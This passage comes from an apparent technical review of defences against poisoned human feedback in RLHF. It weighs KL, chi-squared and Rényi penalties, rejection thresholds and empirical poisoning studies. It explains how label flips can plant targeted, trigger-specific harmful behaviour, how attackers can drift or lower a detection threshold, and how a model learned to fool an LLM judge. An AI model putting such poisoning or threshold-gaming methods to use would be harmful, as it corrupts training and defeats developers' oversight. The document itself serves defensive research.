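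The theorem also describes wasted training more than damage. A companion result shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't rise much when the KL divergence is tiny, and that average true utility can't fall much either if utility has a fixed range. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. An update whose true KL divergence is at most 0.071 nats can therefore raise the overall share of harmful responses by at most 19 percentage points. The rule does provide this guarantee, but it is rather loose. It allows 19 points per update and covers the average over prompts, so an update can make responses to a rare trigger harmful and still easily stay within the limit. An attacker can also get close to the limit. In the first example, flipping 70% of the labels lowered the share of good responses by 12 points at 0.029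 nats, where the inequality allows just over 12.

### The case where KL regularisation works

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also has a positive result. If the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true utility. Under these conditions, a high learned reward is evidence of a good response, because high scores are at least as easy to reach through high utility as through errors that inflate the score.

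The tail condition may well hold in practice. The paper tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though the one for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and the search for high-scoring sequences covered only a tiny part of what a model could write.

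Malicious labels break the independence assumption. If an attacker reverses every preference, the learned reward is $-V$, where $V$ is the true utility, so the error is $-2V$. The error's tails are as light as those of the true utility, but the utility determines the error exactly, and the best responses have the most negative errors. Weakening the KL penalty therefore moves the policy toward the worst response instead of the best.

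The effect of a partial attack depends on whether more or less than half of the labels are flipped. In the 50–50 example, flipping 30% of them leaves a reward about 0.35 times the honest one, and with a weak enough KL penalty the policy still moves to A. If 70% are flipped, the factor is −0.35, and the policy moves to B under the same penalty. A targeted attacker can reverse the reward on one subject while leaving it accurate everywhere else, so the error again depends on the content of the prompt.

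Reward error and true utility are probably dependent even without an attacker. Kwa and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which stronger optimisation against small reward models eventually lowered true utility, even though the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They suspect that dependence between error and utility explains this discrepancy. They also show that a slight dependence can be enough to cause the problem. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only for mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher scores keeps picking mediocre responses with large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and characterises how severe the effect is in different cases.

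Malicious labels might also create heavy tails, though only in a limited way. In the Bradley-Terry formula, when every label on a pair agrees, a larger reward gap always fits slightly better, so no finite gap is best. An attacker who supplies all the labels about a trigger phrase could therefore push the rewards there very high, up to whatever limit the developer's training settings impose. This is a guess about extreme values on rare prompts, and neither the theorem nor the experiments in *Catastrophic Goodhart* address it.

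### Would another divergence do better?

One possible response is to replace KL divergence with a stricter measure. Two lines of work do this, and both improve on KL divergence against reward errors that come from honest data.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

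Chi-squared divergence differs from KL divergence mainly in how it treats responses that the reference model hardly ever gave. When the new policy makes such a response more common, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its probability under the reference model, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

This makes a difference for rare triggers. The earlier attack made the model almost always give a response it used to give once in about 150 attempts. The chi-squared divergence on the triggered prompts is about 147, so if 0.1% of prompts contain the trigger, the attack adds 0.147 to the average. An ordinary update of 0.05 nats has a chi-squared divergence of roughly 0.1, which the attack would more than double. However, the test set still has to contain the trigger, and an attacker can add less to the average by promoting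 a less surprising response. Raising a response's probability from 10% to 90% on the triggered prompts adds only 0.007.

Chi-squared divergence does not help with the 50–50 example. The reversed policy is the honest policy with A and B swapped, and swapping them leaves the reference model unchanged. Any measure that uses only the probabilities must therefore give both policies the same value. For chi-squared this value is 0.36, and for the batches with 30% and 70% flipped labels it is 0.058. If the reference model already prefers A by 80 to 20, the chi-squared divergence is 0.56 for the reversed reward and 0.12 for the honest one. This gap is wider than the one KL divergence gave, so the stricter measure does strengthen the signal when KL divergence already provides one.

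The mathematical guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* rests on an assumption that an attacker can violate. It requires the learned reward to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward, over responses from the reference model. Then, for any new policy,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{learned}}}{\sigma_{\text{learned}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

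where each $\Delta$ is the improvement in a reward over the reference model and each $\sigma$ is that reward's standard deviation. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. The closer the correlation is to 1, the less the policy's movement counts against it.

A fully reversed reward has a correlation of −1 with the true reward, so the theorem doesn't apply. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude this case deliberately, because they reserve the term reward hacking for stand-ins that were reasonable at first, and they give the reversed reward as an example of one that was never reasonable. They also prove that a learned reward will correlate highly with the true reward if its average squared error is small compared with the true reward's variance. For a reversed reward, that error is four times the variance. A developer can't check this condition from the suspect labels alone,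 because the error is measured against the true reward.

A targeted attack satisfies the assumption and still causes harm. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward on 99.9% of prompts and is reversed on the other 0.1%, and that rewards vary equally in both groups. The overall correlation between the learned and true rewards is then 0.998. The theorem gives a strong guarantee about the average true reward, but improvements on the 99.9% can satisfy that guarantee while the model gives dangerous answers to the rest.

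Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks. In the RLHF task, where nobody had flipped labels, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one supplied the training signal. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. Nearly all the benefit came from using either penalty, and the 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the spread across the KL runs.

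The paper's second proposal is to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. An ordinary comparison covers only the choice of action within each situation. The difference matters when small changes in action add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy's actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on actions, the true reward in this simulation was about −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. With a KL penalty on occupancy measures, it was −48,900.

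Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that receives a prompt and gives one response. For KL divergence, this also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so small differences cannot lead to the same text by different paths. The measures can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A developer training such an agent might have good reason to prefer occupancy measures, but they too describe only what the policy does, not whether it is good.

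*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the heavy-tail problem with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. KL divergence is the limit as the order approaches 1, order 2 is $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$, and higher orders penalise large increases in probability more severely. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed cap on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also caps how much the average reward can rise. For these rewards, the cap rules out policies that collect huge rewards with almost no KL divergence.

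The experiments trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. A stronger reward model that wasn't used in training scored the results. Under the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when a policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model happened to score highly.

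The attack in the second experiment was on a finished reward model, with no false labels in its training data. The transformation in the first experiment preserved the order of the rewards, whereas a label flip changes it. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove applies to whatever reward the developer trains on. If annotators have reversed that reward, the bound limits how much of the reversed reward the policy can collect in one update.

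## Why rejecting updates can also stop useful learning

Rejecting an update throws away whatever was useful in the batch. A rule that catches only some harmful updates could still be worth having, but catching them is not enough to make the model better.

### Almost every batch is mixed

Suppose 20% of the labels in a large pool are malicious and the developer draws batches of 64 at random. The chance that a batch contains no malicious label is $0.8^{64}$, or about 6 in ten million. A typical batch has 13 malicious labels and 51 honest ones, so rejecting it discards about four honest labels for every malicious one.

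The batches are also too similar for rejection to lower the malicious share of labels much. The number of malicious labels per batch has a standard deviation of only 3.2. Even a perfect detector that counted these labels and discarded the worse half of all batches would lower the malicious share only from 20% to about 16%, and the developer would lose nearly half of the honest labels. With batches of 10,000, the share would fall only to 19.7%. The rejection rule can't count malicious labels, so it would do worse.

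If a developer trains a separate candidate update on each annotator's batch, always from the same checkpoint, a rejection discards only one person's work. However, each rejection then becomes a judgement on that person, and KL divergence is a poor basis for such a judgement compared with methods that estimate each annotator's reliability. An annotator who labels only medical questions, or who has unusual but sincere tastes, may move the model much further than colleagues do.

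This problem also occurs in federated learning. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, found that attempts to filter out attackers also filter out honest users whose data are unusually diverse. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, also notes that when participants' data differ widely, robust methods can mistake honest updates for outliers, which harms training. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), these differences also help attackers by making malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across many devices, assumes that every participant is honest to avoid having to tell them apart.

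### Large corrections cause false alarms

The rule's second premise, that honest feedback doesn't move the model unusually far, is false when the model has a serious fault. Suppose the policy recommends the leftover antibiotics, response B, 90% of the time. Honest annotators prefer A in 36 of 37 comparisons, and with $\beta = 1$, one round of training raises the probability of A from 10% to 80%. The KL divergence on this prompt is 1.36 nats.

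If the policy moves by the usual 0.050 nats on all other test prompts, the earlier threshold of 0.071 nats will reject this correction whenever the fault affects more than about 1.6% of the test set.

A large improvement can't avoid a large divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for the best policy under a KL penalty,

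$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the gain in average reward. The bracket adds the KL divergences in both directions, a sum known as the Jeffreys divergence. In the antibiotics example the two divergences are 1.36 and 1.15 nats, which sum to 2.51. The reward gap between A and B is $\ln 36$, or about 3.58, and the probability of A rises by 0.7, so the average reward also rises by 2.51.

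The equation holds only for the optimal policy. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained much less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence, so a large divergence does not prove a large gain. The equation also refers to the reward used in training, so if annotators have reversed that reward, it gives the size of the loss.

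A KL threshold thus limits how much one accepted update can help, as well as how much it can harm. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain in reward is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ when the reward has light tails under the reference model, where $\sigma$ describes how widely the reward varies under that model. At 0.071 nats, the limit is 0.38 times $\sigma$. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, which depends on the reward's tails. When the rule rejects honest batches, they therefore tend to be the ones that would have helped most.

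### When the rule pays

Whether the rule helps overall depends on what it saves and what it loses. For single-annotator batches, it helps only if

$$\text{malicious share} \times \text{catch rate} \times \text{harm} \;>\; \text{honest share} \times \text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{gain}.$$

The catch rate is the fraction of malicious batches that the rule rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of honest batches that it rejects. Harm is the damage a rejected malicious batch would have done, and gain is the improvement a rejected honest batch would have brought.

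Suppose 20% of batches are malicious, and the rule rejects half of them along with 30% of honest batches. Suppose also that each honest batch improves the model by 1 and each malicious batch damages it by 1. Without the rule, average progress per batch is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.60$. With it, average progress is $0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.46$. The rule slows the model's improvement by almost a quarter, even though it stops half of the attacks. It would increase average progress only if each malicious batch did more than 2.4 units of damage.

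These rates are invented, but the condition shows how well a detector must distinguish malicious batches from honest ones. If a malicious batch does as much harm as an honest one does good, and 20% of batches are malicious, the catch rate must be more than four times the false-alarm rate. If only 5% are malicious, it must be more than 19 times as high. A rule that rejects both kinds of batch equally often only slows training down. The previous section's examples come close to this, since reversed labels often produced the same divergence as honest ones or less.

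False alarms may be much rarer than 30%. If the rule rejected only one honest batch in 740, as a three-standard-deviation threshold would under ideal conditions, its catch rate would be just over 0.5%. A developer who collects similar batches every week and has no serious faults left to correct might come reasonably close to those conditions. They are much harder to meet early in training, or after the developer introduces a new subject, when honest batches vary more.

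Assuming an average gain of 1 for every honest batch also understates the learning lost, because the rule tends to reject the larger improvements. If the rejected honest batches had a gain of 2 each, the harm would have to exceed 4.8 for the rule to be worthwhile. However, the malicious batches it catches are probably also worse than average, which makes the rule more useful.

Harm could well be several times the gain, because one dangerous answer may matter more than many small improvements. With a harm of 5, progress would be −0.20 per update without the rule and 0.06 with it. The rule would then be better than accepting every update, but only slightly better than not training. However, the catch rate is likely to be lowest for some of the worst attacks, such as those on rare prompts.

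### Staying close to a weak model

Even a perfect detector wouldn't improve the model, because rejecting false labels doesn't reveal the correct ones. A policy that recommended leftover antibiotics 90% of the time before the rejection will still do so afterwards. It improves only when the developer accepts useful feedback from another source.

Rolling back therefore works best when the checkpoint is good, just as the KL penalty needs a good reference model. According to Lambert, that penalty is, as of 2026, the most popular way to keep RLHF from changing the model too much.

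Staying close to the reference policy can be the wrong strategy when that policy is weak. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied four simulated control tasks, including insulin dosing and traffic control, with reference policies that were far from optimal. One baseline trained on a flawed, hand-written reward while staying close to the reference. Their method collected preferences between the reference policy's behaviour and the new policy's, and used them to learn a correction to the reward. It beat the constrained baseline and ended up better than the reference policy in all four tasks. It still matched or beat the baselines when the researchers replaced the reference with a randomly initialised policy.

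The simulated annotators in that study were honest, though their labels included some random noise. A method that learns from comparisons would also learn from malicious ones, so the study doesn't show that the method would withstand an attack. It does show that a poor reference can still be useful for comparison, and that corrected preferences can achieve what limiting movement away from the reference can't.

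Results from language models are more mixed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school mathematics with and without a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. When a fixed program checked the answers, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a model three times as large, the penalty made almost no difference. When another language model judged the answers, the larger model learned to fool the judge without the penalty, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas with the penalty it rose to 55.5%. The penalty therefore reduced the smaller model's learning when the reward was reliable, but prevented the larger model's collapse when the reward was easy to exploit.

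Ackermann and colleagues also tested the reference resets described earlier while training models to summarise Reddit posts. For three of four models, the resets raised by 8 to 16 percentage points the share of summaries that beat a reference summary. They made little difference for the fourth. Weakening the penalty didn't produce the same improvement, so the researchers attribute the benefit more to how the resets change the course of training than to letting the model move further from where it started. With malicious annotators, moving the reference forward would also make any damage in an accepted policy part of the new reference.

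### How attackers can use the threshold

The developer sets the threshold from past updates, and attackers may have influenced those too. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple detector from computer security with this weakness. The detector calculates the mean of past data, flags any point too far from it, and updates the mean with new data. An attacker can repeatedly submit points just inside the limit and drag the mean towards an attack that the detector would originally have flagged.

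The effort this takes depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it keeps all of it, the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the mean. Kloft and Laskov show that if it keeps only a fixed number of points, the number needed grows only linearly. Keeping more data is safer, but it makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also prove that capping the attacker's share of the data can strictly limit how far the mean moves.

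Their detector has a fixed limit around a moving mean, whereas the rejection rule's threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations, so it also rises when past values become more spread out. Suppose the developer starts with the same six past updates and always calculates the threshold from the latest six. If each new update has a KL divergence just below the current threshold, five updates raise the threshold from 0.071 to about 0.22 nats, which is high enough to accept the fully reversed antibiotics batch at 0.193. Keeping the whole history would slow the rise, but the threshold would still reach about 0.17. This is a worst case, because an attacker who controls only some of the labels can't set the divergence so precisely.

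Pushing the threshold down may be easier. In the 50–50 example, flipping 30% of the labels cut the divergence from 0.193 to 0.029 nats. Suppose attackers do this for six rounds, and the recorded values lie between 0.028 and 0.032, with a mean of 0.030. The threshold falls to about 0.034. When the attackers stop, the next batch produces an ordinary divergence of 0.050 nats, and the rule rejects it. The developer records only accepted updates, so the threshold stays where it is, and the rule keeps rejecting ordinary batches until someone resets the threshold.

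Attackers can also try to provoke rejections directly. Kloft and Laskov mention "red herring" attacks, in which junk data causes false alarms and may eventually lead the operator to switch the detector off, but they don't analyse them. In RLHF, suppose the honest labels in a mixed batch already produce a KL divergence of 0.065 nats. An extra change of 5 nats on about 0.12% of the test prompts would be enough to push the batch over the threshold, and the honest labels would be rejected with the rest. The attacker wouldn't normally see the developer's KL measurements and would have to guess how much to add. Single-annotator batches prevent this, since attackers can then get only their own labels rejected.

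### Ways to reduce the losses

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to shorten an oversized update, as TRPO does, and spread a large correction over several rounds. On a test set containing only the antibiotics question, moving from 10% to 80% good responses would take at least five updates below the 0.071 threshold. If each update needs a new weekly batch, users are exposed to the fault for an extra month.

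Smaller steps also make slow drift easier to hide. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes a remedy from federated learning, which smooths each participant's updates over time so that honest ones vary less and malicious ones stand out. To copy this in RLHF, a developer would have to separate the annotators' contributions and track them over many rounds.

The developer could also have people review rejected batches before discarding them. With the invented rates above, the rule would send 34% of all batches to review, and about 71% of those would be honest. If the reviewers recognised every honest batch, average progress would rise to 0.70, compared with 0.60 without the rule. Review would then be better than having no rule only if the expense per reviewed batch were less than about 0.29 of the value of an honest batch. Reviewers could also correct false labels, which the rule can't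 do. But Wu and colleagues warn that even manual screening can't reliably separate poisoned preferences from unusual tastes, and reviewers who see only rejected batches would not see the attacks that the rule missed.

The developer could instead test whether an update makes the model better. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes defences in which the central server keeps a clean dataset and uses it to evaluate and filter participants' updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) compared several defences against colluding attackers who made up 20% or 40% of 1,000 participants. Looking for outliers in model accuracy seemed to give the best protection. This supports judging updates by their results, although open-ended conversations often lack the known answers that classification tasks have.

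For a language model, someone trustworthy has to judge new responses from each candidate, and small changes take many judgements to detect. If about half of the responses are good, a fall of two percentage points is only twice the standard error even with 5,000 judged responses from each model. A smaller test could catch larger failures, but neither test would reliably find an attack tied to a phrase that the test prompts don't contain. The developer must also pay for the judgements and keep the test set away from the annotators being checked.

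## What experiments on poisoned feedback show

Most of the numbers so far come from small invented examples. Researchers have also poisoned real preference datasets and trained models on them, and a few have tested whether limiting or measuring how much a model changes during training stops the attack.

### How many false labels an attack needs

In 2023, Wang, Wu and colleagues published an early demonstration, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They trained LLaMA-7B on a public dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. Their attack, RankPoison, flips selected labels to make the model's answers longer, which costs money because many providers charge by the token. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to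 86 tokens.

The attack changed the usual quality measures only slightly. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. An external classifier rated 9.9% of the poisoned model's answers harmful, compared with 7.4% for the clean model. Flipping labels at random was less effective and easier to notice. It made answers longer on 57.1% of prompts, and 13.7% of the answers were harmful. Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the effect to questions beginning with "How". This worked less well, because answers became longer on 70.2% of those questions but also on 54.4% of the others.

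The attack succeeded even though the training objective included a KL penalty. A rejection rule might not have stopped it either. KL divergence adds up along a response, so if the divergence per token stays the same, answers that are 36% longer have a divergence about 36% higher. An update that would have measured 0.050 nats would then measure 0.068, just under the threshold of 0.071 from the example of six past updates. Measured per token, the divergence would not increase. This is only a rough estimate, because the divergence per token probably changes too.

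Wu and colleagues measured how few labels an attacker needs to flip. Using a 30,000-pair version of the same dataset, they targeted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. After they flipped only 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, the poisoned reward model ranked that response above all the others. Flipping the same number was also enough to move the best response to the bottom. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed.

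They then trained a policy with the poisoned reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target response. Without an attack, the policy gave this response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. If the previous checkpoint also gave the response less than 1% of the time, the KL divergence on that prompt is at least 4 nats. A developer who looked at that prompt would almost certainly notice the change, but it adds only about 0.004 nats to an average over 1,000 prompts.

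The language-model setting was unusually easy to attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's fairly small set of prompts and responses, which makes many answers nearly identical, so a few flipped labels around the target reinforce each other. Success varied much more in simulated robot control. With 10% of labels flipped, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on a robot called Hopper, but only slightly more than half the time on two others.

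The full dataset came from only 70 annotators, so the average annotator supplied 1.4% of the labels, more than the attacker's 1% budget. Wu and colleagues calculate that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6%. However, their attacker could choose the most useful labels anywhere in the dataset, whereas a real annotator can flip only the comparisons they receive, and probably few of those would be close to the target. In the control tasks, an attacker who saw only part of the data did worse, though success fell fairly slowly.

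Wu and colleagues also tested four existing defences. Three of them, including Meta-Sift, removed comparisons that were statistical outliers or that the reward model fitted badly. The fourth, ALIBI, uses a technique from privacy research to make training less sensitive to individual labels. Meta-Sift needed too much computation to use on the language model, and the other three had little effect there when 0.3% of the labels were flipped. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of a 10% attack from 100% to about 60%. All four defences work on individual comparisons, which provide far more information than a KL check uses.

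These two studies share several authors, a base model and versions of the same dataset, and Wu and colleagues ran their language-model experiment only once. The studies show convincingly that a small budget can be enough, but not how often it would be on other data.

### Why theory sometimes asks for many more

Theoretical work gives a less uniform picture. For the same simplified class of policies as before, Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular target policy exactly needs at least

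$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target, so its length describes how hard the honest labels would push a model away from that target. One flip pushes back with a force of at most $2\beta$.

The number of flips an attacker needs also depends on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose each flip pushes with a force of 1 and the honest labels resist with a force of 10. If all the flips push the same way, 10 are enough. If each pushes at right angles to all the others, the combined force of $K$ flips is only $\sqrt{K}$, so the attacker needs 100. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which lets a developer rule out every attack on a given target that uses fewer than a certain number of flips. The effect of direction also fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their own result, since near-identical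 responses make flips push the same way.

Their experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset are small. In one they flipped 7 of 50 labels, and in another 10 of 401. They chose the flips first and defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, so a successful attack was guaranteed to exist. The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can find the right flips, but they don't show how many a real attacker would need.

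In the 50-label experiment, the absolute differences between the clean and attacked policies' probabilities totaled about 0.224. If this is an average over prompts, about 11 percentage points of probability moved from some responses to others. On the 50–50 antibiotics prompt, an 11-point shift gives a KL divergence of about 0.024 nats, roughly a third of the example threshold.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. For a model that receives a prompt and gives one response, one of their results is that the attacker needs no more than about

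$$\frac{1}{\xi}\left(\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar{n}\,\|\omega^\dagger\|\right)$$

added comparisons. Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\omega^\dagger$ is the list of weights in a reward function that would produce the attacker's target policy, $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps the learned weights small, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.278. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives about seven false comparisons for every honest one. Yang and colleagues describe the result as showing that an attacker must add numerous pairs, in proportion to the size of the dataset.

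KL regularisation enters through $\omega^\dagger$. As in DPO, a policy's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model, up to a constant. Doubling $\beta$ therefore doubles the rewards the attacker has to create, and a target far from the reference model needs larger rewards than one nearby. A strong KL penalty might therefore seem to make attacks harder.

The formula is only an upper bound. That many comparisons are always enough, but a cleverer attacker might need far fewer. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many comparisons any attacker needs, but only for DPO. It equals a quantity that depends on the distance between the target and the reference model, minus the number of honest comparisons. If the quantity is 3,000 and the dataset has 10,000 honest comparisons, the bound is −7,000, which rules out nothing. The bound is informative only when the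 dataset is small or the target is very far from the reference model.

The attackers also have different goals. Nika and colleagues study what even an attacker who can write comparisons freely would need to impose a complete policy, with the right probabilities on every prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker wanted to promote one response. A malicious annotator with a narrow goal is much closer to Wu and colleagues' attacker, so the large numbers from theory offer little reassurance.

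### A KL penalty against poisoned responses

Blagoev and colleagues come closest to testing a defence based on KL divergence. They trained four copies of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a small language model, on school mathematics. The copies shared their answers with each other, and one copy was malicious. An automatic check gave each answer a reward of 1 if the final result was correct and 0 otherwise.

In the attack used to test KL regularisation, the malicious copy of the model inserted a fixed, meaningless phrase into correct solutions. Each prompt received 12 answers, 3 of them poisoned. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt and applies the resulting score to every token in the answer. A poisoned solution with the right final result therefore trains the model to produce both the correct mathematics and the phrase. With no defence, almost all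 of the honest copies' answers contained the phrase after about 40 rounds of training.

Blagoev and colleagues repeated this experiment with a KL penalty, using weights of 0.01 and 0.1. They report that the penalty provided "minimal defense" and harmed learning when nobody was attacking.

The exact solution for the best policy suggests why. Suppose the 3 poisoned answers are correct and the 9 honest ones are wrong, as might happen early in training. GRPO then gives the poisoned answers a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58, a gap of 2.31. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of a poisoned answer over a wrong one by $e^{23.1}$, or about 10 billion, compared with the reference model, so even an extremely rare phrase can become common. The gap shrinks as the honest copies improve, so this calculation describes only the start of training.

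This experiment used a KL penalty with poisoned responses and automatic rewards, not a rejection rule with human labels. A rejection rule might have done better against this attack. If the reference model would produce the phrase once in a million answers, a policy that almost always produces it has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from that model. A developer who measured the divergence would have had a good chance of noticing. But a malicious annotator usually can't insert a phrase of their own, as this attack did.

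Two other defences examined each answer separately. The first accepted an answer only if every token was among the 50 that an honest copy ranked most likely at that point. The second used a larger language model, Qwen-2.5 14B, to judge whether the answer was correct and free of suspicious content, and set the reward to 0 if it failed either test. Blagoev and colleagues tried both defences against four attacks.

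| Attack | Result without defence | Token-probability check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless phrase in the reasoning | In almost all answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Use of the attacker's code library | In over half of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of relevant answers | Did not stop it | The model learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
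| Needlessly long but correct answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check is a useful comparison because, like a KL check, it treats unlikely text as suspicious. It stopped the attacks that added text an honest model would rarely write. It missed the false sum because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, which the attacker had selected from the model's own output.

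A malicious annotator also selects from the model's own output, so the long answers are the closest of the four to an attack through labels, and they defeated both defences. RankPoison also aimed for longer answers and succeeded under a KL penalty. These two attacks show the weakness in practice, but both targeted answer length, so they don't prove that probability checks miss everything an annotator might promote.

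The judge accepted only 3.75% of the answers with the inserted phrase and 1.5% of those with false sums, but it also rejected about 25% of honest, high-quality solutions. For the inserted phrase, its catch rate of 96% is about 3.8 times its false-alarm rate of 25%. Under the earlier condition, with harm equal to gain, that ratio makes filtering worthwhile when a quarter of answers are malicious, as in this experiment, but is not quite high enough when a fifth are.

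A bigger judge with 32 billion parameters rejected only 4% of honest solutions but accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. It therefore rejected answers with the phrase about 16 times as often as honest ones, which is a much better ratio, but the answers it accepted might still be enough to teach the model the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues also let the models judge incoming answers themselves, which failed because the models ended up accepting everything.

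They considered filtering out answers with unusual rewards but rejected the idea because an unusual answer is not necessarily malicious. Early in training, the model needs to learn from the rare correct answers. In their set-up, if 1 answer in a group of 12 is correct, its reward is 3.3 standard deviations above the group's mean, so a filter with a limit of three standard deviations would discard the only correct answer. This is the same problem that the rejection rule has with large corrections, but within a single prompt.

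### Measuring how far models drift apart

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, test a defence closer in form to the rejection rule. Many devices, some malicious, fine-tune a small language model on their own data. The developer trains several models in parallel, each on updates from a different random group of devices. When the distance between models exceeds the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, the developer can roll back a model or isolate the devices that contributed to it.

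The idea is that a group with more attackers will pull its model away from the others. Behfar and Mortier calculate the expected squared distance between the parameters of two models after one round:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2 = \frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\,\|b\|^2 + p\,V_m + (1-p)\,V_h\Big)$$

Each model receives $n$ updates and takes a step of size $\eta$. A fraction $p$ of the devices are malicious and add the same bias $b$ to their updates. $V_h$ and $V_m$ measure how much honest and malicious updates vary around their own averages.

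The paper's introduction presents an increase in distance as a necessary result of poisoning, but according to a remark in the appendix, poisoning "does not unconditionally increase divergence". Suppose 20% of devices are malicious, and both the honest variation $V_h$ and the squared length of the bias are 1. Without an attack, the bracket equals 1. If malicious updates vary as much as honest ones, it rises to 1.16, which gives the developer a modest signal. If the attackers coordinate to send identical updates, $V_m$ is 0 and the bracket falls to 0.96. The poisoned models are then closer together than honest ones would be, even though both have moved in the attackers' direction.

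This happens because the comparison can't detect a shift that the models share. On average, the attackers move every model by $\eta p b$, and that shift cancels when the developer subtracts one model from another. The remaining difference comes from how many attackers each group happened to contain. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the devices are malicious and is the same at 30% as at 70%. The KL divergence in the 50–50 antibiotics example had a similar symmetry, because a measure of distance doesn't depend on which side is right.

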